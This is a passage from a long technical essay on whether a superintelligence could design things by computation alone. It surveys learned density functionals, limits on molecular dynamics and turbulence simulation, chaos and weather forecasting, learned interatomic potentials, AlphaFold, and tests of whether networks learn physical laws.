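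The researchers trained Skala in two stages. They first trained the network to predict accurate energies from electron densities computed with an older functional, B3LYP. Then, more briefly, they ran Skala in full DFT calculations and trained it on the densities it produced. Without this second stage, a functional may be accurate on another functional's densities but not on its own. When Abdallah and colleagues first ran a learned functional of theirs on its own densities, its error rose from 3.2 to 4.5 kcal/mol, and retraining removed the gap.

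The first version of Skala was trained on about 150,000 energy differences, and version 1.1, released in 2026, on about 400,000. Most of these energy differences came from coupled-cluster calculations, without new laboratory measurements. Before training, the researchers removed from the data any molecules of more than two atoms that also appeared in their two main tests.

One of these tests, GMTKN55, covers 55 kinds of problem in the chemistry of main-group elements, such as carbon, oxygen and silicon. Of the functionals compared, Skala had the lowest error on 32 of the 55. The table shows its overall score, its average error on one set of 76 reaction barriers, and how much an error of that size changes a predicted reaction rate at room temperature.

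| Functional | Type | Overall error (kcal/mol) | Barrier error (kcal/mol) | Effect on a rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| revPBE | Cheap | 8.35 | 7.84 | 560,000-fold |
| B3LYP | Hybrid | 6.38 | 5.10 | 5,500-fold |
| ωB97M-V | Hybrid | 3.23 | 1.33 | 9-fold |
| Skala 1.1 | Cheap | 2.80 | 1.75 | 19-fold |

Skala is much more accurate than other fast functionals, although the best hybrids still do slightly better on these barriers. In a separate test on the energy needed to break small molecules into atoms, Skala's average error was 0.92 kcal/mol for molecules that coupled cluster describes well. On a graphics processor, the part of the calculation that involves the functional took at most 30% longer with Skala than with a standard fast functional, and hybrids took three to six times as long as Skala.

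Luise and colleagues report that Skala had very little training data on transition metals such as iron, and none from systems where coupled cluster itself is unreliable. It also uses an older, fixed correction for the weak attraction between molecules.

Several 2026 studies tested Skala further. In *Molecular Implementation of the Machine-Learned Skala Exchange—Correlation Functional in CP2K through GauXC*, Pöschel, Pototschnig and colleagues (2026) built Skala into CP2K, a widely used simulation program, and reproduced Skala's average error on a smaller set of molecular tests to within 0.012 kcal/mol. But Skala ranked eight arrangements of six water molecules poorly, with an average error of 5.44 kcal/mol, hardly better than the 6.10 of a standard functional that takes little computation.

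Skala wasn't trained on solids, and its results for them are mixed. *Native implementation of the machine-learned Skala exchange–correlation functional in CP2K* (Pototschnig, Pöschel and colleagues, 2026) reports that Skala predicted the energies of thirteen forms of ice to within about 0.3 kcal/mol on average. Its band gaps for fifteen materials were off by an average of 0.43 eV, which is about as accurate as common hybrid functionals and much better than LDA's 1.41 eV. But in another test, it put the atoms too close together in all ten crystals, by about 1.5% on average.

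Excited molecules, in which an electron has moved up to a higher energy, are also outside the training data. In *Beyond the Ground State*, Trushin and Kühne (2026) tested two kinds of excited state in twelve small molecules. Skala predicted the energy of each kind better than three conventional functionals did, but it was worse than two of them at predicting the difference between the two energies. Those two functionals put both energies too low, so much of their error cancelled in the difference.

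These tests suggest that a learned functional can work well outside its training data, because the rest of the DFT calculation supplies most of the physics. They also show that a user can't easily tell in advance which properties it will get wrong. Someone who saw only the good results for ice would not have expected the functional to predict too small a size for the crystals.

Building in more of the known physics and training on metal surfaces can also improve these functionals. Abdallah and colleagues did both with CIDER26SS, using only 2,670 data points. It solved a well-known puzzle about carbon monoxide on platinum, an important catalyst. In experiments at low coverage, the molecule sits on top of a platinum atom, but standard functionals that need little computation place it in the hollows between atoms. CIDER26SS predicted the right position and a binding energy of 1.23 eV, within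 the measured range of 1.20 to 1.28 eV. A second version, trained without any data on solid platinum or its surface, did almost as well. However, CIDER26SS predicted only about a fifth of the measured attraction between oxygen molecules and graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick.

The training data for such functionals can come from other calculations, so an AI could keep improving them without a laboratory, as long as some slower method gives the right answers to learn from. Better functionals would also improve learned interatomic potentials, which are trained on DFT data and predict the forces between atoms with far less computation.

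### Whether a superintelligence could find much better methods

titotal's main objection to optimism is that mathematics limits how accurate a calculation can be in a given time, and that no law of the universe guarantees a fast method for every task. An AI can't get around a mathematical limit by being clever. Whether any such limit applies to the problems engineers face is a separate question.

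Computer scientists have proved some limits on density functional theory (DFT). The main result comes from Norbert Schuch and Frank Verstraete's *Computational Complexity of interacting electrons and fundamental limitations of Density Functional Theory* (2007, published in a journal in 2009). *Computational Complexity in Electronic Structure* (2012) explains that evaluating DFT's exact functional is QMA-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem whose answer a quantum computer could efficiently check. Most experts expect that no computer, quantum or ordinary, can solve all such problems quickly. *The computational complexity of density functional theory* (Whitfield, Schuch and Verstraete, 2013) showed that even with an approximate functional, DFT is NP-complete in the worst case, which puts it in the same class as many hard scheduling and routing problems.

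These theorems are about the worst case. If the experts' assumptions hold, no single method is fast on every conceivable input, including inputs designed by a mathematician to make the electrons encode a difficult puzzle. The theorems don't show that steel, a drug molecule or a catalyst is such an input. There is also some reason to expect useful materials to be easier. If every method took too long to find a material's lowest-energy state, the material itself would probably not settle into that state either, and an engineer would have no use for knowing it. titotal points out that, similarly, the shortest route through many cities is hard to find, but a fast method always finds a route at most 50% longer.

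The FeMo-cofactor is a hard case that a new idea made tractable. This cluster of seven iron atoms, one molybdenum atom, nine sulfur atoms and a carbon atom sits in the enzyme that turns nitrogen from the air into ammonia. Some researchers thought ordinary computers couldn't simulate it, and it became a standard target for quantum computers. *Classical computational simulation of the FeMo-cofactor model to chemical accuracy* (Zhai, Li and colleagues, 2026) estimated the lowest energy of a widely used model of the cluster with an uncertainty of about 1 kcal/mol, or about one part in 14 million of the total energy. An earlier attempt with one of the same methods had an estimated error of 63 kcal/mol.

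The researchers recognized that the cluster has a huge number of competing states, most of which are fairly simple, so the main task is to rank them. They started from 78,750 guesses, discarded nearly all of them with faster methods, and ran the most demanding calculations on the last few. Two very different methods then gave energies within about 0.6 kcal/mol of each other. The most demanding steps took about 2.8 million processor-core hours, which is a lot to calculate one energy but well within reach of a large laboratory or an AI company.

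The final energies depend on extrapolations that have no formal theoretical basis, and the model holds the atoms still and includes only 113 electrons. For a larger and more realistic model, Zhai and colleagues used a simpler method whose relative energies for the states can be wrong by about 5 kcal/mol. At room temperature, an error of that size changes the predicted ratio of two states' populations several thousandfold. The energy of the resting cluster is also only the starting point for understanding how the enzyme makes ammonia.

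Quantum computers are attractive for chemistry because they can represent ψ directly in the states of their qubits, the quantum counterparts of bits. Representing the FeMo-cofactor model takes 152 qubits, and correcting errors takes many more. In January 2026, chemists were still comparing estimated running times for this problem. One estimate was that a suitable quantum computer would take 8.6 hours to reach an accuracy of 1 kcal/mol, if it started from a good enough approximation. Zhai and colleagues calculated that the Frontier supercomputer, used with perfect efficiency, would need 46 seconds for their most demanding set of calculations with extrapolation, or about 23 hours for one without it. Quantum computers may eventually outperform classical computers on such problems, but this problem is no longer evidence that chemistry needs them.

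A superintelligence would probably find better methods than today's. Human researchers made large improvements within a few years with Skala and the FeMo-cofactor work. AI systems also solved several famous open problems in mathematics in 2026, and inventing an algorithm is partly a mathematical task. It is much less certain that an AI could reach chemical accuracy for every material, or do so with little enough computation to follow thousands of atoms as they move.

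An AI would also have to know when a new method was right. For ordinary organic molecules, it could check a density functional against coupled-cluster energies without a laboratory. For many transition-metal compounds, computationally demanding methods like coupled cluster need checking too. The reference values in *How Accurately Can We Describe Spin Crossover?* come from measured transition temperatures and are intended partly for testing those methods. Suitable measurements are scarcer for unfamiliar chemistry such as mechanosynthesis (building molecules by pushing atoms into place), because chemists have carried out so few of the reactions.

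## Long times, large systems and chaos

Even an AI that could calculate the forces on every atom exactly and instantly would have to follow the motion forward in time to learn what a protein, a wing or a storm will do. Simulating a protein may take more steps than a computer can complete in a human lifetime, and simulating the air around a wing may take more grid points than a computer can store. In chaotic systems, small errors in the starting measurements also grow until the forecast is useless, even if the rest of the calculation is perfect.

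### One second of a protein's motion

Molecular dynamics is the standard way to simulate moving atoms. A program uses an interatomic potential to find the force on every atom, moves each atom slightly according to Newton's laws, and then finds the forces again. The steps have to be shorter than the fastest motion. In a protein, bonds to hydrogen vibrate about once every 10 femtoseconds (a femtosecond is 10⁻¹⁵ seconds), so a typical step is 2 femtoseconds. One millisecond of motion then takes

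10⁻³ / (2 × 10⁻¹⁵) = 5 × 10¹¹ steps,

and one second takes 5 × 10¹⁴. Many proteins need milliseconds or longer to fold or to change shape.

The steps in a simulation of atoms have to run in order, because each one starts from the positions the last one produced. *Breaking the mold* (Perez, Thompson and colleagues, 2024) explains why this has limited how much time simulations can cover. Until about 2005, processor clocks kept getting faster, which sped up every step. Since then, most of the growth in computing power has come from adding processors, which have to exchange atoms' positions at every step. Extra processors let a simulation include more atoms but cover hardly any more time.

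A newer graphics processor can also speed up large simulations much more than small ones. The developers of Amber, a widely used simulation program, report that an Nvidia RTX 4090 simulated 1,639 nanoseconds per day of a small protein in water, using a lengthened time step of 4 femtoseconds. The newer RTX 5090 reached 1,655 in tests by the computer vendor Exxact. On a virus with a million atoms, the newer card was 39% faster.

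Two kinds of machine run molecular dynamics much faster. D. E. Shaw Research built the Anton computers solely for this purpose, and according to *Anton 3* (Shaw and Moraes, 2021), a 512-node version simulates a million atoms at 100 microseconds per day. Perez and colleagues reached 1.144 million steps per second for tantalum, a metal, on a programmable Cerebras chip made from a whole silicon wafer with 850,000 cores. More accurate simulations run more slowly. Li, Li and colleagues needed 12,000 nodes of the Fugaku supercomputer to simulate 149 nanoseconds per day with a neural-network potential close to quantum accuracy (*Scaling Molecular Dynamics with ab initio Accuracy to 149 Nanoseconds per Day*, 2024).

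| Machine | What it simulated | Simulated time per day | Time needed for one second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fugaku, near-quantum accuracy | Atoms with a neural-network potential | 0.149 microseconds | 18,000 years |
| Frontier supercomputer | Tantalum | Under 0.3 microseconds | Over 9,000 years |
| One Nvidia H100, 2-femtosecond steps | Protein in water, 23,558 atoms | 0.78 microseconds | 3,500 years |
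| Cerebras wafer, 1-femtosecond steps | Tantalum, 200,000 atoms | 99 microseconds | 28 years |
| Anton 3, 64 nodes, 2-femtosecond steps | Protein in water, 24,000 atoms | 169 microseconds | 16 years |

A superintelligence could presumably design faster chips, but even a machine a hundred times faster than the Cerebras wafer would take about 50 days to run the 5 × 10¹⁴ steps. At the same clock speed, it would have to finish each step in about 7 clock cycles instead of 743. Better software is making accurate potentials faster to compute. *Wisevolve Potential Engine* (2026) reports 109 million atom-steps per second with learned potentials on a single RTX 5090. If that rate held for 24,000 atoms, the simulation would run at about 4,500 steps per second, the same speed Amber reaches on an H100 using a much simpler potential.

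kevinbdsouza, in *The Physical World is the Hidden Compute*, describes an experiment as a way of getting the universe to do a computation for us. A real protein moves hundreds of millions of times faster than Anton can simulate it. But the simulation shows where every atom is, which no laboratory instrument can do for a protein in motion.

Many computers do help when the slow process is a rare jump. Suppose a protein waits one second, on average, before changing shape, and the change itself takes a microsecond. An AI could simulate 100,000 copies for 10 microseconds each, which adds up to one second, and expect to catch about one jump. At Amber's speeds, this would take 100,000 graphics processors about a week. This approach works only if the protein's chance of jumping doesn't depend on how long it has already waited. If the protein has to pass through a series of slow stages, no short run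 will reach the last one.

*Score dynamics* (2023) describes several other shortcuts. Some programs merge groups of atoms into heavier beads, which move slowly enough to allow longer time steps, and others push the system over energy barriers. The score dynamics method uses a neural network to jump ahead by picoseconds, each of which would take 500 ordinary steps. Perez and colleagues warn that methods that push the system can give good averages but distort the timing. Those that preserve the timing often require the user to already know a lot about the process.

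### Why engineers don't simulate every eddy

The equations for flowing air and water are also well known, but turbulent flow contains swirling eddies of many sizes. The range of sizes depends on the Reynolds number, which compares a fluid's tendency to keep moving with the friction inside it:

Re = speed × length / kinematic viscosity

The kinematic viscosity of air is about 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ square metres per second. A wing that measures 2 metres from front to back and flies at 75 metres per second therefore has a Reynolds number of 10⁷.

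The largest eddies are roughly Re^(3/4) times as wide as the smallest. A direct numerical simulation, which computes all of them, needs about that many grid points in each direction, or Re^(9/4) in total. The number of time steps also grows roughly as Re^(3/4), so the total work grows as Re³. For Re = 10⁷, this gives:

- 180,000 points in each direction
- 5.6 × 10¹⁵ points in total
- 10²¹ updates of a single point

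Storing the air's velocity and pressure at every point would take about 180 petabytes, nearly twenty times the memory of Frontier. If each update of a point took 1,000 arithmetic operations, a computer that does 10¹⁸ operations per second would need 12 days at perfect efficiency. Fluid programs usually reach a few percent of a computer's peak speed, so a year is more realistic.

This estimate is far too pessimistic for a smooth wing, because it assumes that fine turbulence fills a two-metre cube. The turbulent layer is only about 3 centimetres thick at the back of the wing, according to the formula Yang and Griffin (2020) use in *Grid-point and time-step requirements for direct numerical simulation and large-eddy simulation*. Their grid also gets coarser away from the surface, where the smallest eddies are larger. For a flat strip a quarter as wide as it is long, their formula gives roughly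 10 billion points, which a supercomputer can handle today. A whole airliner is much harder because it has far more surface and a higher Reynolds number. They estimate that the computation required still grows as Re^2.91, so a tenfold higher Reynolds number requires about 800 times as much.

Engineers therefore compute some of the turbulence and approximate the rest. A large-eddy simulation computes the motion of the large eddies and uses a formula for the effect of the small ones. If it also uses a formula for the flow next to the surface, the amount of computation grows only as Re^1.14.

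For everyday design work, engineers more often average over all the eddies and solve for the mean flow. Eddies carry fast air into slow air and slow air into fast, and the averaged equations don't determine how strongly they do so. A common solution, the k–ε model, treats the mixing as extra viscosity:

extra viscosity = 0.09 × k² / ε

Here k is the energy of the turbulence and ε is the rate at which friction uses it up. The 0.09 and the other constants in the equations for k and ε come from measurements of flows. Engineers set one of them by measuring how quickly turbulence dies away behind a wire grid in a wind tunnel.

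These constants work well for flows like those used to set them. They are less reliable when the air separates from the surface, as it does when a wing is about to stall, and a designer needs to know when that will happen. An AI could replace some of the wind-tunnel measurements with direct simulations of small, simple flows, but it would still have to check whether the same constants suit a new shape.

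### How fast errors grow

Neither a faster computer nor a finer grid would make every system predictable. Around 1890, the mathematician Henri Poincaré found that three bodies pulling on each other by gravity can move chaotically. Highfield (2026) recounts in *How Science Works* that Poincaré noticed this only while correcting a mistake in an essay that had already won a prize. In a chaotic system, a small error grows exponentially:

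error at time t = starting error × exp(λt)

The constant λ depends on the system. A forecast is useful until the error reaches some tolerable size, which happens at

T = (1/λ) × ln(tolerable error / starting error).

If the starting measurement is a thousand times more accurate, the forecast time T grows by ln(1000)/λ, or about ten times the period in which errors double. The gain is the same whether the original forecast was good for an hour or a month.

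A double pendulum, one pendulum hanging from the end of another, is a simple example. In *Non-Physical Intelligence Has A Ceiling*, the blogger chaotropy analysed IBM researchers' films of a real one. Equations with eight fitted coefficients predicted its motion to within a tenth of the arm's length for a median of 0.91 seconds. chaotropy then ran the equations from two starting points that differed by less than the camera could measure, and the runs stayed together for 1.40 seconds. By this estimate, a perfect model would extend the prediction by only half a second, and a camera ten times sharper would add about one second more. The 1.40-second figure is approximate because it assumes that the camera's errors vary randomly from frame to frame.

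In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) found that small differences between forecasts doubled about once a day in GraphCast, a learned weather model from Google DeepMind. At that rate, measurements a thousand times more accurate would add ten days to a forecast, and another thousandfold improvement would add ten more. This calculation sets no final limit on forecast length, as long as measurements can keep improving.

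In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that there is a limit, because errors in small eddies grow faster than errors in large ones. An error in a small gust spreads to eddies twice as wide, then to eddies twice as wide again, until it reaches whole weather systems. In ordinary turbulence, an eddy half as wide turns over in about 63% of the time. Suppose the last stage, into the largest systems, takes five days. The stage before it takes 3.1 days, the one before that takes 2.0, and so on:

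5 + 3.1 + 2.0 + 1.2 + … = 13.5 days

Measuring smaller and smaller eddies adds terms to the sum, but the terms shrink so quickly that the sum never exceeds 13.5 days. But if small eddies have much less energy than this calculation assumes, they turn over no faster than large ones, so every stage takes equally long and the sum has no limit.

The familiar two-week limit on weather forecasts predates this argument. Vonich and Hakim trace it to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, in whose early computer model errors doubled every five days. They note that Lorenz's 1969 model left out friction and the temperature contrasts that power storms, a weakness he later acknowledged. More complete models have given limits of about 15 to 17 days outside the tropics and more than 20 days within them.

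Vonich and Hakim looked for the limit another way, by adjusting GraphCast's starting conditions so that its forecasts more closely matched the weather recorded in 2020. This cut the ten-day forecast error by an average of 86% across 732 starting times. In 61 cases fitted to 32 days of weather, the forecasts remained useful for 27.5 days and kept some skill for 33. The adjustments were about as large as the usual errors in weather analyses, so the adjusted starting conditions were plausible.

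Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because finding the starting conditions required knowing the outcome. Some of the adjustments also compensated for errors in GraphCast. When Vonich and Hakim gave the same starting conditions to Pangu-Weather, a learned model from Huawei, the error after four days fell by 21%, compared with 62% in GraphCast.

Learned weather models may also be unable to show how far ahead the atmosphere can be predicted. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, found that these models lack the very rapid growth of tiny errors on which Lorenz's argument depends. One model could even run the weather backwards with some skill for 6.5 days, which should be practically impossible because friction destroys information about the past. They blame the training data, which leave out small, fast motions. Forecasts from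 the version of Pangu-Weather with 24-hour time steps stayed skilful for 9.3 days, compared with only 2.0 days for the version with one-hour steps. Error growth in the one-hour version was closer to that of a physics-based model.

GraphCast may therefore have stayed close to the real weather for a month partly because it lacks the small motions that would have made its forecast diverge. Vonich and Hakim suggest instead that small motions affect large ones only weakly, in which case the real limit is well beyond two weeks. Repeating their experiment in a detailed physics-based model would help to settle this. Theoretical limits deserve some suspicion, since one earlier estimate held that forecasting from past data alone would require 10³⁰ years of records, and today's learned models do it with about 40 years.

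### When averages, limits or feedback are enough

An aircraft can fly safely through turbulence that nobody predicted. Its designers don't need to know where each gust will be, only how strong gusts get and how the aircraft responds to them. This is the main reply to arguments from chaos, and it applies to a lot of engineering.

A designer often needs only an average. The paths of individual atoms in a simulated liquid are chaotic, so two nearly identical runs soon have their atoms in different places, but the liquid's density and pressure are still the same in both. Chaos even helps, because the system quickly loses the traces of its starting state and a short run can sample many of its possible states. Biologists, too, often want to know which shapes a protein can take, not their order. According to Herald & Review's *AI model speeds exploration of how proteins move* (2026), University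 of Illinois researchers used an AI model to map motion in more than 18,000 human proteins in two days.

Perez and colleagues point out that an average can seem to settle on a value while the simulation is trapped in one group of states, and the value is then wrong. Averages are also little help in predicting slow damage. A turbine blade stretches over years of heat and load, but molecular dynamics can cover only microseconds, so engineers test samples at higher temperatures and extrapolate.

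Sometimes the designer needs to know the worst conditions a design will face. US rules for large airliners specify gusts that the structure must withstand, up to 56 feet per second at sea level. Limits like this are based on long records of what aircraft have met in flight. A new environment may have no such record, and a learned model is a poor substitute. Hassanzadeh and colleagues list unprecedented weather extremes among the known failures of learned weather models.

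Feedback can replace much of the prediction. A controller measures what the system is doing, corrects it, and measures again before the error grows much. Errors in chaotropy's pendulum double about every 0.3 seconds, so with 100 measurements per second they would grow by only about 2% between measurements. chaotropy gives the example of a dragonfly, which can't know where its prey will turn but adjusts its course 30 to 70 milliseconds after the prey does, and catches it about 95% of the time. Each new weather forecast also starts from fresh observations.

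This lets a designer succeed on the first try without an accurate long-range forecast, but the machine needs sensors and controls that act faster than the errors grow. The designer also has to know roughly how the machine will respond to a correction, because a push at the wrong moment makes an oscillation worse. Some processes leave no time for feedback. A laser-driven fusion capsule, for example, collapses within billionths of a second, so its shape and the laser pulse have to be right beforehand.

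The engines of the Saturn V Moon rocket were a hard case for all of these methods. Pressure waves in the combustion chamber could strengthen the flame, which strengthened the waves, until they destroyed the engine. Engineers couldn't predict this from the average flow, and the controls of the time were too slow to counteract the waves. chaotropy reports that the engine took about 3,200 full-scale tests, some 2,000 of them in the programme to cure this instability. Engineers eventually set off small explosive charges inside running engines to check that the waves died away. Modern simulations would probably have made many of those tests unnecessary, though they too need a model of how turbulence mixes and burns the fuel.

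## Models that learn physics from data

A learned model can do without the equations because its neural network has trained on a large number of examples. In training, a program gives the network an input, such as the state of the atmosphere at noon, and compares its output with the right answer, such as the recorded state at six in the evening. The program then adjusts the network's weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over millions of examples. Scientists now rely on three kinds of learned model in particular:

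| Learned model | Input | Output | Training data | What it skips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interatomic potential | Positions and elements of atoms | Energy and forces | Quantum calculations | Solving for the electrons |
| AlphaFold | A protein's sequence | The protein's folded shape | Measured shapes and related sequences | Following the protein as it folds |
| Weather model | State of the atmosphere | Its state some hours later | Decades of past weather | Solving the equations of moving air |

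These models are fast mostly because they skip steps. A density functional theory (DFT) program re-estimates the electron density until it stops changing, and a conventional weather model simulates the atmosphere in steps of a few minutes. A network instead computes the answer directly, with a fixed amount of arithmetic. Du reports that GraphCast makes a ten-day forecast in under a minute on a single chip, while conventional models take hours on a supercomputer.

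A model that learns physics from data can fail on cases outside the range of its training data. When a pendulum swings no more than 10° to either side, the width of the swing changes the time each swing takes by less than 0.2%. A network trained only on such swings could fit its data almost perfectly while ignoring the width. But a swing out to 90° takes 18% longer than a small one, and nothing in the training data would reveal the mistake. A solver that uses the pendulum's equation gets both cases right.

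### Forces between atoms

Most interatomic potentials calculate the energy of a group of atoms, then derive the forces from how that energy changes when an atom moves slightly. Older potentials use simple formulas, which are fast but limited in accuracy. Learned potentials come close to the accuracy of the quantum calculations they train on, as Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues explain in *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials* (2026). They are fast because distant atoms hardly affect each other, so the network can calculate each atom's share of the energy from nearby atoms alone. Doubling the number of atoms therefore doubles the computing time, whereas in DFT it increases the time eightfold.

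In *ILMlip*, Hänseroth and Dreßler (2026) trained a family of potentials designed for speed on DFT results for 110.6 million structures covering 89 elements. On one Nvidia B200 graphics processor, a small version simulates one nanosecond of motion in 10,000 copper atoms (a million steps) in under 15 minutes. It is 920 times faster than MACE-OMAT-0, a well-established learned potential.

Researchers usually judge these potentials by how well they agree with DFT. Matbench Discovery, a public ranking, tests whether they can pick out the stable crystals among about 250,000 hypothetical ones. The best score, where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.57 to 0.94 in about three years. ILMlip's versions score between 0.75 and 0.91.

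Hart and Pursley (2026), in *How good are universal MLIPs for alloys?*, tested fourteen potentials on 1.45 million structures, nearly all of them alloys, from a DFT database that none had trained on. They also compared DFT databases with each other. Two databases typically differed by 6 to 8 millielectronvolts (meV) per atom for the same crystal, and a few very large disagreements raised the average to between 16 and 30. After the energies were put on a common scale, the best potential agreed with the test database about as closely as another DFT database did. Some 15,000 results looked like failures of the potentials, but most of those that could be checked against a third database were errors in the test database. For ordinary alloys, a good learned potential can replace DFT with almost no loss of accuracy.

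A model that agrees with DFT can still disagree with experiment. ILMlip's melting points for seven metals and salts were off by 58 K on average, and its densities for molten alkali chlorides, the family that includes table salt, were 11 to 18% too low. Hänseroth and Dreßler trace part of the density error to a weak attraction between atoms that the DFT calculations in the training data left out, so more data of the same kind would not correct that part.

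Errors are larger for chemistry outside the training data, and no dataset covers much of chemistry. *Bias in Universal Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials and its Effects on Fine-Tuning* (Wong and Yang, 2026) compares a recent dataset of 83 million molecules with the 166 billion possible organic molecules that have up to 17 atoms, not counting hydrogen. The paper also applies a potential trained on solid crystals to a liquid, a solution of choline chloride and citric acid with dissolved cobalt and lithium. Such potentials systematically underestimate forces and energies outside their training data.

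A few dozen new DFT calculations reduced the error, but the result depended on how Wong and Yang chose them. When they simulated the liquid with the original potential, ran DFT on up to 50 snapshots, and retrained once, the typical energy error fell from 21 to about 10 meV per atom. When they retrained after every ten or so snapshots and continued the simulation with the improved potential, it fell below 6 meV per atom. Simulations with the potentials retrained only once also showed chemical reactions that don't really happen. These simulations entered arrangements of atoms that the original simulation never reached, so the retraining had not covered them.

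Retraining can correct most of a large error. DFT gives an energy barrier of 0.83 electronvolts (eV) for a sulphur atom to jump between sites in a damaged sheet of molybdenum disulphide. ILMlip at first predicted 0.35 eV, which would make the jump rate at room temperature more than a hundred million times too high. After a few minutes of retraining on about 2,000 snapshots, it predicted 0.75 eV, which still makes the rate about 20 times too high.

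In another of Hänseroth and Dreßler's tests, on potassium hydroxide dissolved in water, retraining cut the error in the forces by about three-quarters but made the predicted spreading rate of water molecules less accurate. The molecules spread 8% too slowly with the original potential and about 1.6 times too fast with the retrained one. An AI that used such a potential would have to check the property it cared about, because a low average error in the forces doesn't guarantee that the potential predicts that property accurately.

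The old formulas are sometimes as good as learned potentials. Maździarz (2026), in *Are universal machine learning interatomic potentials (uMLIPs) a real alternative*, compared the two on atom-thin sheets of four materials. The formulas were slightly better for molybdenum disulphide and silicon, and learned potentials were better for germanium and tin. Learned potentials train mostly on three-dimensional structures, which may explain why they did no better.

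### Weather and hurricanes

Learned weather models are unusually easy for the public to check, because everyone finds out within days whether a forecast was right. Google DeepMind forecasts hurricanes with the same model it uses for everyday weather. According to eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026), a DeepMind paper published in *Nature* in August found that DeepMind's three-day hurricane forecasts are on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts.

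The 2026 hurricane season supports this. In Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026), the meteorologist Michael Lowry gives results up to 6 September for the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific. DeepMind's model predicted storms' paths better than any other publicly available model, and beat the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts by as much as 30% at five days. It predicted storms' strength about as well as the Center did, but the best strength forecasts came from a method that blends several models and corrects their biases. Meszaros reports in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026) that in October, conventional models first predicted that Hurricane Isaias would head towards southeastern Louisiana. DeepMind's model predicted from the start that it would head towards the western Florida Panhandle, where it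 came ashore.

A learned model's success at one task is weak evidence that it will succeed at another. The European weather centre's model predicted storm paths in 2025 about as well as DeepMind's, but its forecasts of storm strength were worse than assuming the historical average. A likely reason is that the standard record of past weather has grid squares about 31 km wide, which blur the narrow ring where a hurricane's winds are strongest. In August 2026 the centre added a correction that cut the error in strength by two-thirds when its developers tested it on the 2025 season.

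That record, called ERA5, combines decades of observations with a physics-based model that fills the gaps between them. A learned weather model's skill therefore comes partly from the physics-based models it outperforms. ERA5 also includes many past hurricanes, so one season of accurate hurricane forecasts is weak evidence that a learned model can predict storms unlike any on record.

### AlphaFold as an argument

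A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. If each of 100 amino acids could take just three positions, the chain would have 3¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, possible shapes. Simulating the atoms' motion as the chain folds can take a trillion steps or more. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts the shape directly from the amino acid sequence, without trying every possible shape or simulating the folding.

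AlphaFold 2 starts by lining up a protein's amino acid sequence with related sequences from other species. When two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often goes with a compensating mutation in the other, so pairs that change together are probably close together. The network learned to turn these hints into a three-dimensional shape by training on proteins whose shapes biologists had already measured. Biologists had been measuring protein shapes since the late 1950s, mostly by growing crystals and scattering X-rays off them, and the public Protein Data Bank held about 170,000 structures by the time DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2.

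According to Du, AlphaFold 2 has predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins, nearly every protein with a known sequence. Fortune (2026) describes this as solving a 50-year grand challenge, and Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry for the work.

People who expect thought to replace experiments have good reason to cite AlphaFold. Computer scientists had proved that even simplified versions of the folding problem are NP-complete and so, like DFT, hard in the worst case. Physical simulation was far too slow for most proteins. Neither obstacle prevented a solution, because natural proteins are not worst cases and predicting their structures didn't require simulating how they fold. DeepMind trained AlphaFold on structures that biologists had already measured for other purposes, so it needed no new experiments. Other supposedly intractable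 problems may have similar shortcuts, and a superintelligence would be better than people at finding them.

But AlphaFold depended on existing measurements, so no AI, however clever, could have trained it in 1971, when the Protein Data Bank opened with a handful of structures. A better learner might have needed far fewer than 170,000 structures, or got more from physics, but it would still have needed some data to learn from. The related sequences are also a kind of experimental record, because evolution tested each of them in a living organism. AlphaFold is less accurate for proteins with few known relatives. It also predicts only a protein's shape, and Du notes that predicting what a protein does from its shape is still hard.

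Applying this approach to another problem requires a source of examples. For interatomic potentials they come from DFT, so an AI with enough computers could produce as many as it liked without a laboratory, though they would include DFT's errors. Protein structures came from laboratories, and hurricane records accumulated only as hurricanes occurred. For much of biology the examples don't exist yet, and Du writes that a single experiment can take months and cost millions of dollars. A designer can't repeat what DeepMind did with proteins when trying to predict something that nobody has measured in bulk and no solver calculates well.

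### Whether prediction leads to physical laws

Each of these models handles one kind of problem. To judge a new design, an AI would have to solve problems it wasn't trained on, which is easier if it has learned the underlying laws. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network picks up such laws while it learns to predict.

They trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, on 10 million simulated solar systems. It learned to predict the planets' positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. The researchers then trained it further on examples of the gravitational force on a planet, which Newton's law gives as

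F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its star, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. A network that had already worked out this law should have needed very little help. Instead, its predicted forces were poor. The researchers searched for the formulas that best described them and found a different nonsensical one for each of five samples of solar systems. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), in which distance plays no part.

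The test was harder than it looks because the force on a planet is directly proportional to the planet's mass, and the training data contained almost no information about that mass, which hardly affects the planet's orbit around a much heavier star. The comparison model that recovered Newton's law was given the masses as inputs. However, the distance between planet and star could be calculated from the positions in the training data, and three of the five formulas still left it out.

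Vafa and colleagues found something similar with networks trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello. The networks nearly always produced legal moves. When the researchers trained one further to reconstruct the board, it often got the board wrong, but the incorrect boards allowed the same legal moves as the real ones. The networks had learned little more than their training task required. An engineer who used a model that predicts orbits very well to calculate the load on a tether would get a badly wrong answer.

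Networks can learn some physical rules from examples, though. Rotating a molecule doesn't change its energy, and most learned potentials have this rule built in. Bigi and colleagues left it out and found that, with enough training data, a potential learned the rule closely enough to be useful. It could also be faster and more accurate than potentials with the rule built in. They estimate that covering the possible orientations takes about 20,000 examples, which is feasible. Covering every position in space would take infinitely many, so they built in the rule that moving the whole molecule changes nothing. Vafa and colleagues also cite earlier work in which a network with Newton's laws of motion built in recovered his law of gravity from orbits.

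### Video models

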